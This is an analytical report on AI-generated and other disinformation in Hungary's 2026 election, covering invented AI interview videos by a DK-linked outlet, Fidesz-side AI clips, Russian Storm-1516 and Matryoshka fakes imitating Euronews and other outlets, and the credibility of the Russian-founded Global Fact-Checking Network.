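Between 4 and 7 February 2026, the Facebook page of Ellenszél ("Headwind"), an online news outlet with close ties to DK, published six videos that look like short interviews. In each, someone asks a Hungarian living abroad whether they will vote in the Hungarian election. The person says they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, and the conversation ends in mocking laughter. All of these people are AI-generated. By 10 March, each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 plays.

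One clip suggests that Hungarians abroad will vote for Fidesz only to get money for renovating their churches, and that they don't care about the state of Hungary's hospitals and schools. The Russian state news agency TASS described it in *Analysis shows active use of AI-generated content for voter manipulation in Hungary* (2026), a summary of findings by the Russian-founded Global Fact-Checking Network. The network noticed very symmetrical faces, plastic-looking expressions and a running time of exactly 15 seconds, and wrote that the clip had no AI label.

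The network's claim is plausible, although the network is not a neutral source and Demény and colleagues do not say whether the videos had labels. In *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, Lakmusz journalists Fülöp and Teczár (2026) thought that some viewers might have believed the interviews really happened, which would be less likely if each video had a clear label.

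DK wanted to take the vote away from Hungarian citizens who live permanently abroad. They vote by post, and many belong to Hungarian minorities in neighbouring states. DK's leader, Klára Dobrev, announced a billboard campaign on the subject on 17 February, ten days after the last of the six videos. Political Capital quotes the slogan as "Only DK would take away the voting rights of Hungarians beyond the border!" The word "only" was aimed at Tisza as much as at Fidesz. According to Demény and colleagues, the videos could make opposition voters in Hungary resent Hungarians abroad and so strengthen DK's message.

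The main claim in the videos was largely true. Postal voters overwhelmingly chose Fidesz in April, so a reporter could probably have found real ones who supported Orbán. But the AI-generated interviews also portrayed postal voters as laughing at people in Hungary and selling their votes for a new church roof, which the election results don't show. Someone who knew how postal voters usually vote might have trusted the interviews more because of it. Lakmusz's *Circumventing Meta's ban with AI-generated campaign videos* found that DK also exaggerated how much the number of registered voters abroad had grown.

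Fülöp and Teczár thought the main aim was to incite hatred of postal voters, even among viewers who recognised the videos as fake. If so, the clips worked much like Fidesz's war videos, which could frighten people who knew the soldiers were not real.

It is unclear whether DK ordered the videos. Their timing and message suggest some coordination, but an outlet close to a party could also have made them on its own initiative. The videos were awkward for DK, which officially opposed AI-generated political content and wanted to regulate it during campaigns. Lakmusz asked in its digest whether DK would do anything about AI videos that helped its own campaign. More videos apparently followed. EDMO describes the campaign as running from February into March, and links to a 3 March Lakmusz article whose headline mentions an "AI Matolcsy", presumably György Matolcsy, the former governor of Hungary's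 central bank.

The six videos are not deepfakes under the usual definition, because they don't show any real person. This also made them harder to answer. Magyar could deny saying the words in the pension video, but no individual postal voter could deny an interview with an invented person.

DK and the Two-Tailed Dog Party both disowned the false-flag AI ads that appeared in their names in Bence Tuzson's constituency. Without evidence that either party was involved, it would be wrong to count the ads as the opposition's work.

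### Magyar and Tisza

Magyar had also used AI without labeling it. In October 2025, AFP reported that he had posted a fake photo of himself in combat uniform in a tongue-in-cheek post explaining why he would not form an alliance with the rest of the opposition.

The photo probably meets Magyar's rule that the use of AI must be "clearly visible and obvious to everyone", since it was a joke and misrepresented only Magyar. It would have failed the government's rule, which required a proper label. But Magyar's rule is lenient. It would also allow NEM's video of him in a bathtub with Zelensky, and it doesn't specify who decides what is obvious. Older users and people scrolling quickly may not recognize a fake that a party's social media team finds ridiculous.

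Apart from this photo, there is little to report about Tisza. *Breaking the Spell* (D-Hub, 2026), a review of the election for pro-democracy campaigners, found that "not much AI content" appeared in Magyar's campaign. D-Hub welcomed Orbán's defeat, so it had no reason to look hard for Tisza's faults. Still, Demény and colleagues looked for AI videos that had reached many people or caused a public argument, and listed none from Tisza.

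Tisza may have had less use for AI because it had plenty of real material and its ordinary posts were already popular. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, sometimes holding more than five events in a day, which gave his team a constant supply of footage. He also posted livestreams and long videos and answered comments, while supporters made their own memes. A later study by Political Capital compared the 50 most popular Facebook posts from each side between 13 January and 13 March. Magyar and Tisza's posts had 4.8 million interactions, against 2.8 million for Orbán and Fidesz.

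Magyar also turned Fidesz's AI videos into content of his own, which *Breaking the Spell* praised. For example, he answered the telephone video, which millions had already watched, by suggesting that Orbán record the "original version" with Putin on the line. He was accusing Orbán of taking orders from Moscow, and Tisza did not need to make an AI video to do it because Fidesz had already paid for one. However, such a joke can also show the original attack to people who had missed it.

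Most of Tisza's own falsehoods did not involve AI. István Kapitány, for example, used misleading data to suggest that emigration from Hungary was worse than from Poland. Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures* examined one of Magyar's favourite claims, that a large share of Hungarian babies are born abroad because so many people have left. It found that nobody can give an exact number, and that the statistics also include the children of dual citizens who live outside Hungary anyway.

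Two of Magyar's other claims were worse, according to Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment*. In February he said that Fidesz politicians were the ones who wanted to bring back conscription. Some of them had expressed views on conscription, but there had been no initiative to reintroduce it, and Magyar was probably referring to something Orbán had said 25 years earlier, before Hungary abolished it.

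Magyar also said that Filipino guest workers were starving and had eaten ducks and goldfish from the zoo. He later said the animals came from the lake in Budapest's City Park. The people who maintain the lake had not noticed any missing animals and had never put goldfish in it. Police had warned that earlier rumours of this kind could encourage hatred of ethnic groups.

About a year before the election, Hungarian Conservative's *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine* reported that Magyar had posted a manipulated video of Orbán about Ukraine's EU membership, two days after calling for disinformation to become a crime. The outlet is friendly to Orbán's government. A manipulated video is not necessarily made with AI, so even if the accusation is fair, the video may be a cheapfake.

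### Satire about Fidesz

Some of the AI content against Fidesz came from satirists. The best-known example is the YouTube channel Éájország, whose name combines a Hungarian spelling of the English pronunciation of "AI" with the Hungarian word for "country". When Balázs Németh of Fidesz complained in 2025 about a flood of AI propaganda, Telex suspected that he meant satire like this rather than his own party's videos. It pointed out that the satirical videos did not have a hundred million forints' worth of advertising or the support of leading politicians.

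This kind of satire is a deep roast, like NEM's bathtub video. Excusing one as humour while condemning the other as disinformation would be inconsistent, although it is reasonable to ask who paid for NEM to show its jokes to millions of people. Éájország is also weak evidence about the opposition parties, because the channel has no known link to any of them.

### How do the two sides compare?

The best figures are the play counts that Demény and colleagues collected on 10 March, but they reported only a range for the six Ellenszél videos. The total would be about 1.0 million plays if five videos had the lowest count and one had the highest, and about 1.8 million if five had the highest and one had the lowest.

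| Publisher | Posts | Total plays |
|---|---|---|
| NEM | 7 | 85 million |
| Fidesz and its politicians | 6 | 5.3 million |
| Ellenszél | 6 | 1.0–1.8 million |
| Tisza | 0 | – |

The Fidesz side therefore had roughly 50 to 90 times as many plays as Ellenszél. Most of that gap comes from NEM's advertising. According to AFP, NEM spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube between 15 June and October 2025, more than any other political organisation in the EU. Without NEM's posts, the Fidesz side had only three to five times as many plays as Ellenszél, even though its remaining posts came from the prime minister and other well-known accounts. Demény and colleagues report no paid promotion for the Ellenszél videos.

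The table covers only prominent videos, so it leaves out small creators on both sides. It also leaves out TikTok, which removed two anti-Fidesz networks but did not report AI videos from either.

The opposition's share of the realistic fakes was much larger than its share of AI videos as a whole. Only two of the Fidesz posts in the table could easily pass for recordings of real events: the pension deepfake, with 500,000 plays, and the clip of Magyar smashing a cardboard Orbán, with 239,000. Together they had fewer plays than the six Ellenszél videos.

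This comparison is somewhat too favourable to Fidesz, because some pro-Fidesz material mixed obvious and hidden deception. NEM's enlistment video, which was played 10 million times, contained the cut recording of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi. NEM also invented a street interview about Tisza's taxes, which the public broadcaster then showed in a news programme.

That street interview is the closest match for Ellenszél's videos. Both used invented, ordinary-looking people to make a political claim sound like public opinion, and AFP found invented citizens in several other NEM videos. The main difference is that NEM's interviewee talked about a tax plan Tisza did not have, while Ellenszél's voters described a real preference for Fidesz and gave an insulting explanation for it. NEM's video did more to mislead voters about what they were choosing, though Ellenszél's were arguably nastier because they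 targeted a minority rather than a party.

### Equal standards and equal blame

Fülöp and Teczár argue that fact-checkers should apply the same standards to both sides without treating them as equally guilty. They write that Fidesz used doctored videos to accuse its opponents of planning conscription, while Tisza used misleading price statistics. They consider these different kinds of disinformation and add that dozens of government-controlled outlets and friendly influencers repeated Fidesz's claims.

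The point about repetition is hard to dispute. The misleading quotation from Ruszin-Szendi spread from a party youth group to an advertised AI video and then to a government pamphlet for pensioners, whereas the state did not help spread any opposition falsehood in this way.

The claim that the two sides' falsehoods were different in kind is less convincing, because it relies on the price statistics, one of the mildest examples available. The story about Filipino workers or the Ellenszél interviews would have made a harder comparison. Fülöp and Teczár discuss Ellenszél later in the same article and are blunt about its purpose, but the interviews show that an outlet on the opposition side was willing to invent people and attribute contemptible remarks to them, just as NEM was.

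Responsibility was also more divided within the opposition. Tisza did not control Ellenszél, and DK was Tisza's rival. By contrast, the prime minister, his campaign director and Fidesz's official pages all posted AI attacks themselves, and one of NEM's founders was a Fidesz candidate. A single Ellenszél interview should be judged as harshly as NEM's fake street interview, but Fidesz was responsible for far more of the campaign's AI disinformation.

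Applying the same standard to everyone did not necessarily hurt Fidesz either. Lakmusz chose not to fact-check obvious AI videos, which exempted Fidesz's two most famous clips. Ellenszél's clips were much less likely to be exempt because they looked real.

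## Who faked reports by Euronews and other news organisations?

Researchers traced most of the campaign's fake news reports to two Russian disinformation operations, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka. Both use media spoofing: they imitate a real news organisation's logo, website or reporters to make a false story seem credible. In the best-documented Hungarian case, a fake Euronews report claimed that Péter Magyar had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa". Only the narrator's voice is known to be AI-generated.

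### The "senile grandpa" report

The fake took four days to put together and spread:

1. On 20 March 2026, someone registered a web address that differed from an ordinary Euronews one only by an extra "us" between "euronews" and "com".
2. On 22 March, Magyar spoke at a rally in the town of Nagykanizsa and posted the full recording on YouTube.
3. By the evening of 23 March, clips of a supposed Euronews report about the speech were circulating on X. A female narrator read out the insult and added that Magyar would withdraw from two agreements with the United States, one on nuclear energy and one on defence.
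4. Posts with the clip linked to an article on the copied website, which had the design of the real one and a real reporter's name at the top.

The makers registered the web address two days before Magyar's speech, so they had apparently decided to imitate Euronews before they knew what he would say. They then took a date and some pictures from the rally.

The video's narrator quotes the insult over muted footage of Magyar on stage. Real broadcasters often present foreign politicians this way, so a viewer in the United States would have had little reason to wonder why Magyar is never heard saying it. The makers also avoided the harder job of cloning his voice and matching it to his lips.

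Euronews and the American fact-checking site Lead Stories both disproved the report. Euronews fact-checkers Paternoster and Batista Cabanas stated in *Impersonating Euronews* that the contents were fabricated and that the website had no connection to the broadcaster. Lead Stories checked whether Magyar had said the words. In *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'*, Malashenko (2026) used a reverse image search to find the original recording, in which Magyar speaks for almost 70 minutes. An automatic transcript of the recording, translated into English by software, did not contain the phrase "senile grandpa".

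Malashenko also ran the narration through two detection programs, which put the probability of an AI voice at 99 and 91.4 per cent. The recording and Euronews's denial disproved the video. The detection scores help to explain how someone made it, but they could not have disproved it, because a real news organisation can also use an AI narrator. TASS reported that even the Russian-founded Global Fact-Checking Network called the video a fake.

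Mostly anonymous accounts spread the clip, posting it in quick succession with similar captions. X's location tool placed them in the United States and Africa. Some of the posts had thousands of views when Paternoster and Batista Cabanas checked, and NewsGuard's Alice Lee later told Desmarais that the claim had spread widely on X. Probably few of the viewers were Hungarian voters, because the report was in English and X matters little in Hungarian politics. An insult to Trump seems better suited to turning his supporters, and perhaps his administration, against Magyar.

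### Sky News, Deutsche Welle and other borrowed logos

A similar video appeared on X on 7 April, five days before the vote, posing as a Sky News report that Magyar was withdrawing from the election. The post claimed he had withdrawn hours after criticising a visit by the US vice president, JD Vance, who had come to support Orbán. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Sky News Report*, found no such story from Sky News or anyone else. The pictures were real news footage and only the narration was fake, but a detection program rated the whole video 99.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Anyone who saw only that score would have misunderstood what AI had done.

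The false Deutsche Welle report was more inflammatory and claimed that a group of Ukrainian refugees had died while trying to set off a bomb near the prime minister's office. Daily News Hungary's *Russian disinformation network spreads fake assassination and coup claims about Orbán* (2026) attributed the video to Matryoshka and listed several others from the same days. In one, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, supposedly revealed that Ukraine's security services were planning a violent takeover in Hungary.

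Other videos used the logo of the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news site. One of them attributed a warning about a Ukrainian-backed coup to Pascal Canfin, a French member of the European Parliament. Lee described another video, with Le Monde's logo, which claimed that a Ukrainian artist had been poisoning Hungarian dogs.

It is not clear that AI was used to make the faked reports. The Kyiv Independent's *How Kremlin disinformation targets Hungary's election* (2026) described unrelated stock footage combined with stolen logos, which anyone can do with ordinary editing software.

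### A pastor, two politicians and a copy of Tisza's website

The people who made fakes for Hungarians mostly invented a news site instead of copying a famous one, and paid Facebook to show the story to people in Hungary.

The first large case concerned Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and longtime critic of Orbán. On 20 February a site called Oknyomozó Riport ("Investigative Report") published an article in which 15 former pupils accused him of sexual abuse. It gave no sources and mentioned three times that Magyar supported him, according to Lakmusz. Iványi denied the accusations and filed a criminal complaint.

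Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026) reconstructed how the story spread. Someone had registered the site on 18 February and filled it with AI-generated articles, backdated as far as 2024, to make it look established. The accusation first appeared on an X page that mainly shares Fidesz propaganda and got a few hundred views there. The next day, 17 English-language channels from Nigeria posted it within a few hours. The site's Facebook page, which had previously belonged to a supposed car repair shop named "Nvghsdv", began running two ads. Within 24 hours they reached 35,000 and 90,000 people, mostly over 55.

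Telex thought the article seemed poorly translated. Among other odd phrases, it said that Iványi "was born in Hungary", which a Hungarian writing for Hungarians would be unlikely to mention. The ads still drew a few thousand reactions, which Telex attributed to real Hungarian users.

In March a second site accused Tisza's defence expert, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, and his cousin of recruiting young Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. Its evidence was a leaflet with the politician's email address and a phone number from the cousin's company. Lakmusz's *Weber’s words manipulated, a very expensive toilet* explained that the leaflet was fake but the phone numbers on it were real. A suspicious reader who looked up a number would have found that it was genuine. One of the five ads for the story ran for a week and reached nearly 100,000 people. Meta removed only one of the five as political.

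A third site linked Tisza's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. EDMO mentions ads for the stories about Iványi and Ruszin-Szendi but not for this one. None of the three stories reached the mainstream media.

In the last week of the campaign, someone made a copy of Tisza's website and added a promise to the copy to bring back conscription. The real manifesto stated that a Tisza government "will not reintroduce conscription". *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections* (Paternoster, 2026) reports that a Facebook page that claimed to be a beauty salon ran two ads for the story. One ad read, "Every 18-year-old should know: conscription is coming back." Most of the roughly 20,000 people who saw the ads were over 50.

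Lakmusz found that a single Facebook page had advertised both the conscription story and an article about a leaked message in which Magyar and Manfred Weber supposedly planned a coup. The same page had earlier promoted a video of Magyar standing up in church in dirty trousers, meant to suggest that he used drugs. Unusually, AI had generated the scene itself.

The table shows what AI contributed to each fake, as far as anyone has reported it, and who attributed the fake to which operation.

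| First seen (2026) | Fake | Part made with AI | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Accusations against Iványi | Other articles on the site | Gnida Project: Storm-1516 |
| About 1 March | Magyar in dirty trousers | The scene | Gnida Project: "likely" Storm-1516 |
| 19 March | Ruszin-Szendi as a recruiter | None reported | Gnida Project: Storm-1516 |
| By 22 March | Deutsche Welle bomb report | None reported | Antibot4Navalny: Matryoshka |
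| 23 March | Euronews "senile grandpa" report | Narrator's voice | Gnida Project: Storm-1516 |
| 28 March | Forsthoffer and Epstein | None reported | Gnida Project: Storm-1516 |
| 7 April | Sky News withdrawal report | Narrator's voice | Paternoster: Storm-1516 |
| Early April | Copy of Tisza's website | None reported | Gnida Project: Storm-1516 |

The Gnida Project and Antibot4Navalny (also known as Bot Blocker) are small groups that track Russian disinformation. "None reported" does not rule out AI, since a language model could easily have written or translated the articles. But these fakes depended much more on a plausible web address, a stolen logo and an advertising budget than on realistic AI video.

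### How do researchers tell Storm-1516 from Matryoshka?

Both operations use stolen logos, so a logo alone doesn't show which one made a fake. Researchers look at the form of the fake and, above all, at how it spreads.

A typical Storm-1516 fake consists of a video and a longer article on a newly registered website. A recurring set of accounts and influencers then shares it. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina first identified the operation in December 2023, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). Microsoft, which tracks such operations, named it Storm-1516.

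Matryoshka mostly produces short videos that imitate news reports. Antibot4Navalny told Lakmusz that the operators post them from real people's hijacked profiles, and that each profile goes silent after one or two posts. The operators also send links to fact-checkers. Lakmusz reported in *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated* that it received emails with links to five Matryoshka videos soon after Antibot4Navalny had identified them. EDMO suspected that the senders wanted fact-checkers to debunk the videos, because a debunking by a well-known site could bring the videos far more attention than the bots had.

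How the fake reports spread is better evidence of who made them than how they looked, because anyone can register a website and copy a layout, but few people can get the same established accounts to post the result. Three investigations independently found a connection with Africa. Telex found the Nigerian channels, Euronews found accounts located in Africa, and *Hungary for more?*, a Clemson report (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), described commercial marketing accounts with links to the continent. According to Defense One's *Orbán’s loss won’t stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they’re beatable*, the Clemson team found 36 such accounts on TikTok, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers, that had posted none of Storm-1516's material before January 2026. They are therefore unlikely to be the anonymous pro-Fidesz accounts on TikTok, most of which were new.

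Marketing accounts have a drawback as evidence, though. They will post for whoever pays, so they suggest that somebody bought distribution without showing who.

### How firm are the attributions?

There are two claims to assess: that the same operation spread these fakes, and that the Russian state was behind it.

The evidence for the first is fairly strong. The Gnida Project made most of the individual attributions, but the Clemson team independently studied the campaign and identified 11 false stories. ISD, a London think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, linked six new websites to Storm-1516, including the Euronews copy. All six dated from the same two weeks and spread false claims in both English and Hungarian, according to ISD's *Russian information operations target Hungarian election* (2026).

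The Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* called the dirty-trousers video a "likely" Storm-1516 campaign, but Lakmusz later wrote that the group had linked it to Storm-1516, leaving out "likely". Researchers also sometimes disagree about who made a fake. The Armenian outlet CivilNet blamed Matryoshka for a fake about Armenia that used CivilNet's logo, while the Gnida Project attributed it to Storm-1516.

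The second claim depends mostly on evidence from outside Hungary. Telex cites US Treasury sanctions documents and a *Washington Post* investigation as evidence of Storm-1516's close ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In December 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over the operation's alleged role in the German election. This is good reason to think the Russian state supports Storm-1516, but it does not show that a Russian official ordered, for example, the attack on Iványi. Murray and colleagues cautiously called the Hungarian campaign "aligned with" the Storm-1516 ecosystem.

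It is unclear whether Hungarians were involved. The Gnida Project told Paternoster that Storm-1516 often hires contractors who know the region and its language, and that the Hungarian videos had their own unusual vertical format. The conscription story also matched what Fidesz candidates were telling voters. But Paternoster found no evidence that Fidesz was behind it, and the bad Hungarian in the Iványi article suggests that its makers had no competent local writer.

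Defense One went further and wrote that Storm-1516 and Matryoshka collaborate, but it offered no evidence. Both attacked Ukraine and Orbán's opponents, but two separate operations with the same political aim would also have done so.

### The reported Kremlin plan

In March, journalists described three separate Russian efforts or proposals to help Orbán. *Putin's GRU-linked Election Fixers Are Already in Budapest to Help Orbán* (Panyi, 2026) reported on 6 March that a three-person team working for the GRU had arrived weeks earlier. Sergei Kiriyenko, Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff, reportedly oversaw the operation from Moscow. The plan was to place social media specialists in the Russian embassy with diplomatic or service passports, to shield them from expulsion. Panyi's sources, security officials from three European countries, did not know whether the team had started work.

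Five days later the *Financial Times* described a proposal by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions for election interference. According to The Moscow Times' summary, *Russia Backs Disinfo Campaign to Aid Orbán’s Re-Election Bid* (2026), the agency proposed making memes, infographics and short videos that looked like the work of ordinary Hungarians, and having influential Hungarians share them. The material would present Orbán as the only leader who could defend the country's sovereignty and Magyar as a "Brussels puppet".

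According to the Gnida Project's summary of a *Washington Post* report, officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, proposed staging an assassination attempt on Orbán and called the idea "the Gamechanger".

The false Deutsche Welle report about a bomb near Orbán's office looks like a version of that plan, and the Russian outlet Agents Media linked the two on 22 March. But the plan was public by then, and Antibot4Navalny says Matryoshka often exploits the news of the day, so its operators could have got the idea from press coverage.

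Russia and Hungary both denied interference. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told the *Financial Times*, "You are most likely making mistaken conclusions based on a fake." On the day the article appeared, he also complained at a Moscow conference that Russia was "rapidly losing the toolkit for our propaganda work abroad". Orbán denied that the Kremlin was trying to influence the campaign, and the Russian ambassador in Budapest accused Magyar of spreading falsehoods, according to DW's *Russia works to 'tip scale' for Orban in Hungary election* (2026). But in a closed meeting of parliament's National Security Committee, the government reportedly said only that it could not confirm the Russians' presence.

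The evidence for the three stories differs in quality. Political Capital noted that many of these reports drew on leaked or intelligence material whose sources remained anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. The *Financial Times* had at least seen the Social Design Agency's proposal, but a proposal is partly a sales pitch, and the claim that the Kremlin approved it also came from unnamed people. In its update on the campaign, which covers events up to late March, the Gnida Project wrote that nobody had yet reported any influence activity by the agency in the Hungarian election.

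How much Orbán's side knew is also uncertain. One of Panyi's sources said that Kiriyenko's team was in active contact with campaign workers connected to the government. The *Financial Times* reported that the Social Design Agency had avoided direct contact with the government for fear of a political backlash. Both accounts can be true because they concern different groups of Russians.

### Russian and domestic reach

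The advertised fakes about Iványi and Ruszin-Szendi each reached about 100,000 people, the largest measured audiences for Russian fakes in Hungary. Ads for the "Tisza Santa Claus" video by NEM, the Fidesz proxy organisation, reached at least 1.9 million people, about 19 times as many as either fake. This is the fairest domestic comparison because both figures count users rather than plays.

Even combined, five Russian ads (the two Iványi ads, the longest-running Ruszin-Szendi ad and the two conscription ads) reached at most about 245,000 people, or 3 per cent of the electorate. That total assumes that nobody saw more than one. The Iványi and conscription ads reached mainly older people, who already leaned towards Fidesz.

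Matryoshka's view counts are a very poor measure of its audience. Most of its posts on X showed around 100,000 views, but Antibot4Navalny thought the operators had inflated the counts, probably with click farms. It estimated that the coup videos got about 100 genuine views each on X. On Telegram, other anti-Ukrainian videos from the same campaign had more than 290,000 views in total.

Russian sources were more prominent on Telegram generally. Reuters' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote* cited research by the group Vox Harbor that ranked sources by how often Hungarian channels forwarded their posts. A German-language site came first, and the next six sources were connected to Russia. Russian material was therefore easy to find on Hungarian Telegram, but the ranking does not measure how many Hungarians read it.

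One unsolved case could change the comparison. The ads from the Facebook profile "Károly Spingler" had audiences that added up to nearly seven million, far more than all the known Russian fakes. The profile's picture shows a Russian businessman, but anyone can copy a photograph from the internet, so it makes little sense to count the profile as Russian without better evidence.

Szilárd Teczár of Lakmusz told Desmarais that at least 90 per cent of the disinformation in the campaign was domestic, and that the share might be even higher after accounting for reach and impact. This is an expert's judgement based on months of monitoring the campaign, not a count. A count would require deciding whether 30 ads for the same video are one item or 30, and whether to class as domestic a claim like the one about conscription, which both Fidesz and Storm-1516 spread. Lakmusz also concentrates on what Hungarians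 see, so it would come across fewer of the English-language fakes on X.

EDMO also held pro-Orbán forces responsible for the vast majority of the disinformation, but it relied heavily on Lakmusz's work, so its conclusion is not really independent. The advertising figures are better evidence. They cover only part of the campaign, but the gap they show is so wide that Teczár's estimate could be off by 20 or 30 percentage points and most of the disinformation would still have come from Hungary.

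## Can the Global Fact-Checking Network's analysis be trusted?

On 16 April 2026, four days after the vote, the Russian state news agency TASS reported on an analysis of the Hungarian campaign by the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which TASS had helped to found. The GFCN described AI-generated fakes, imitation news reports and distorted statistics, and concluded that manipulation had come "from across the political spectrum". Most of the analysis's specific claims are correct, but it is misleading overall. In TASS's account, the GFCN blamed an opposition outlet for AI videos but did not mention Fidesz's.

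### Who runs the network?

The founders presented GFCN at a Moscow forum on disinformation in November 2024 and opened its website in April 2025. TASS's *Global Fact-Checking Network publishes over 100 free training resources* dates the founding to 2025 and lists the founders as TASS itself, the non-profit Dialog Regions and the New Media Workshop, a training centre. Dialog Regions is a subsidiary of ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government set up in 2019. Vladimir Tabak, a former official in Russia's presidential administration, is director general of both organisations, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* (2024). He is also GFCN's director, according to *Fake fact-checking* (2025), which the Lithuanian group Res Publica republished from EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project on Russian disinformation.

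The EU sanctioned ANO Dialog in July 2023. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) accused it of spreading propaganda about the Ukrainian territories Russia had annexed, and linked it to "War on Fakes", a supposed fact-checking channel that spread disinformation about the war. Timofey Vasiliev, who ran the channel and later joined GFCN, is on the same sanctions list. The Social Design Agency, which reportedly proposed a social media campaign for Orbán, is also on the list, but that is not evidence that ANO Dialog had any part in the proposal.

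The United States followed in September 2024 with sanctions on ANO Dialog, Dialog Regions and Tabak. The US Treasury said that ANO Dialog and Tabak had worked for the Russian government in 2022 on fake social media posts containing counterfeit documents. It also said that in 2023 ANO Dialog's staff had identified American and British public figures as possible subjects for deepfakes, and that in 2024 Tabak and Russian officials had discussed bot accounts for a campaign to misinform Americans about where to vote.

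Sanctions are government decisions, not court verdicts, so these claims remain accusations. If they are true, one of GFCN's founders has direct experience of the kind of deception GFCN described in Hungary.

GFCN's name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, founded in 2015. The IFCN has more than 150 member organisations and checks whether they meet its standards. Its director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said in DW's *Is Russia's new fact-checking platform credible?* (2025) that the IFCN did not consider GFCN's work professional fact-checking. She doubted that GFCN's members would be free to publish findings that contradicted the Russian government.

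### What does it promise?

GFCN's *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) states that the network's mission is "to improve the quality and objectivity of information", using real data rather than the "political interests of individual parties". Under the code, members should try to be neutral, keep personal opinions out of their published checks, and explain their methods and sources.

Tabak described the goal differently at the Moscow forum. According to Facta's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, he wanted to bring fact-checkers together "around those who share our views and values". He also ruled out working with the existing networks.

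The code is weaker than it sounds. *The Repost #03* (2025), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, pointed out that the code does not require members to name their editors, declare their funding or use the same method for every check. When members disagree about whether something is true, they decide jointly, with GFCN's management involved. The network's director answers to the Russian state in his other work, so this could give the state a say in the verdict.

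Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, exaggerated slightly in saying that GFCN sets no criteria for citing sources. GFCN's code includes a promise of openness about sources but very little guidance on how members should provide it.

### What is its record?

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, examined 39 GFCN articles in June 2025. At least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members, for instance by reporting on their appearances at Russian forums, according to Nilsson-Julien in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives*. Another article called the seizure of civilian homes in Mariupol "legal" without mentioning that Russia was occupying the city or had displaced its residents. The article ended with a note that it reflected the author's personal position, although fact-checkers are supposed to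 leave such positions out of their work under the network's code.

Rosauro's later count gave similar results. By 22 August 2025 GFCN had published 60 items, of which 20 were about its own activities and only 19 were fact-checks. Seventeen of the 60 criticised the EU.

DW also found factual errors in GFCN articles. One on Romania's election cited a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, the EU's regular opinion poll, as showing that only 14 per cent of Romanians backed the EU's actions on Ukraine and 13 per cent supported Ukraine's candidacy for membership. DW checked the survey and found much higher support. Another article claimed that the Soros family was behind protests against Donald Trump in April 2025, citing grants from the family's foundation to some of the organisers. The grants were for the groups' general work, and the article ignored many other organisers.

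GFCN's defenders reject the charge of propaganda. Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and member of the network, told Rosauro that critics should identify the articles and "state what is in those pieces that is not true". The demand is reasonable, and DW had already met it with the Eurobarometer figures. According to RMIT, GFCN also told RSF that none of its members represented a state. That may be true of many individual contributors, but one of the network's founders, TASS, is a state agency.

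Many of GFCN's critics have an interest in the dispute. Lupa belongs to the IFCN, which GFCN competes with, and EUvsDisinfo is part of the EU's diplomatic service. Their general descriptions of GFCN therefore deserve some caution. The false survey figures are better evidence, because anyone can compare them with the published survey.

### Are its Hungarian claims correct?

The table compares the claims that TASS reported with evidence from other organisations.

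| GFCN's claim | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The Euronews "senile grandpa" video was fake | Lead Stories and Euronews both disproved it in March | Correct |
| The Sky News report of Magyar's withdrawal was fake | Lead Stories disproved it | Correct |
| Ellenszél published AI videos that discredited voters abroad | Political Capital and Lakmusz described the same videos | Correct |
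| An Ellenszél clip had no AI label | Political Capital does not say | Plausible |
| Someone distorted statistics to manipulate voters | TASS gives no example | Too vague to check |
| Disinformation targeted both candidates | TikTok removed networks hostile to each side | Correct, but TASS gives no example aimed at Orbán |
| Manipulation came from across the political spectrum | Fidesz and its allies produced most of it | True but misleading |

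GFCN got the details of the Euronews fake right, including the date of Magyar's speech, the female narrator and the copied website's registration date. It also said Magyar had used a word for "grandpa" only once, around the fiftieth minute, in a passage on social policy. The full speech is on YouTube, so any Hungarian speaker can check this.

Its description of the Sky News fake was also careful. It said the pictures were stock news footage and only the narration was AI-generated, which agrees with Payne's findings.

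Neither finding was new, however. Malashenko had examined the Euronews video by 24 March. TASS reported GFCN's analysis more than three weeks later, after Hungarians had voted.

The Ellenszél claim is accurate, but TASS calls Ellenszél an "opposition outlet" without explaining that it had ties to the Democratic Coalition (DK), a rival of Magyar's Tisza. A reader outside Hungary who has just read that "the opposition" defeated Orbán could easily conclude that the winning side made the videos.

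The claim about statistics could refer to a supposed "official poll" that put Orbán at 68 per cent and Magyar at 35, or to Tisza's misuse of price statistics in its programme. Schenk (2026) pointed out in *NO Hungarian Poll Would Have Orbán At 68% And Magyar At 35%* that the poll figures add up to 103 per cent, and that none of the posts he reviewed linked to a poll. The poll would be disinformation in Orbán's favour and the price statistics an opposition falsehood, so without an example readers cannot tell who was responsible.

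### What is missing?

TASS may have shortened GFCN's analysis, which could explain some of the omissions. But the main conclusions, which TASS quoted at length, mention neither Russia nor Fidesz's AI videos.

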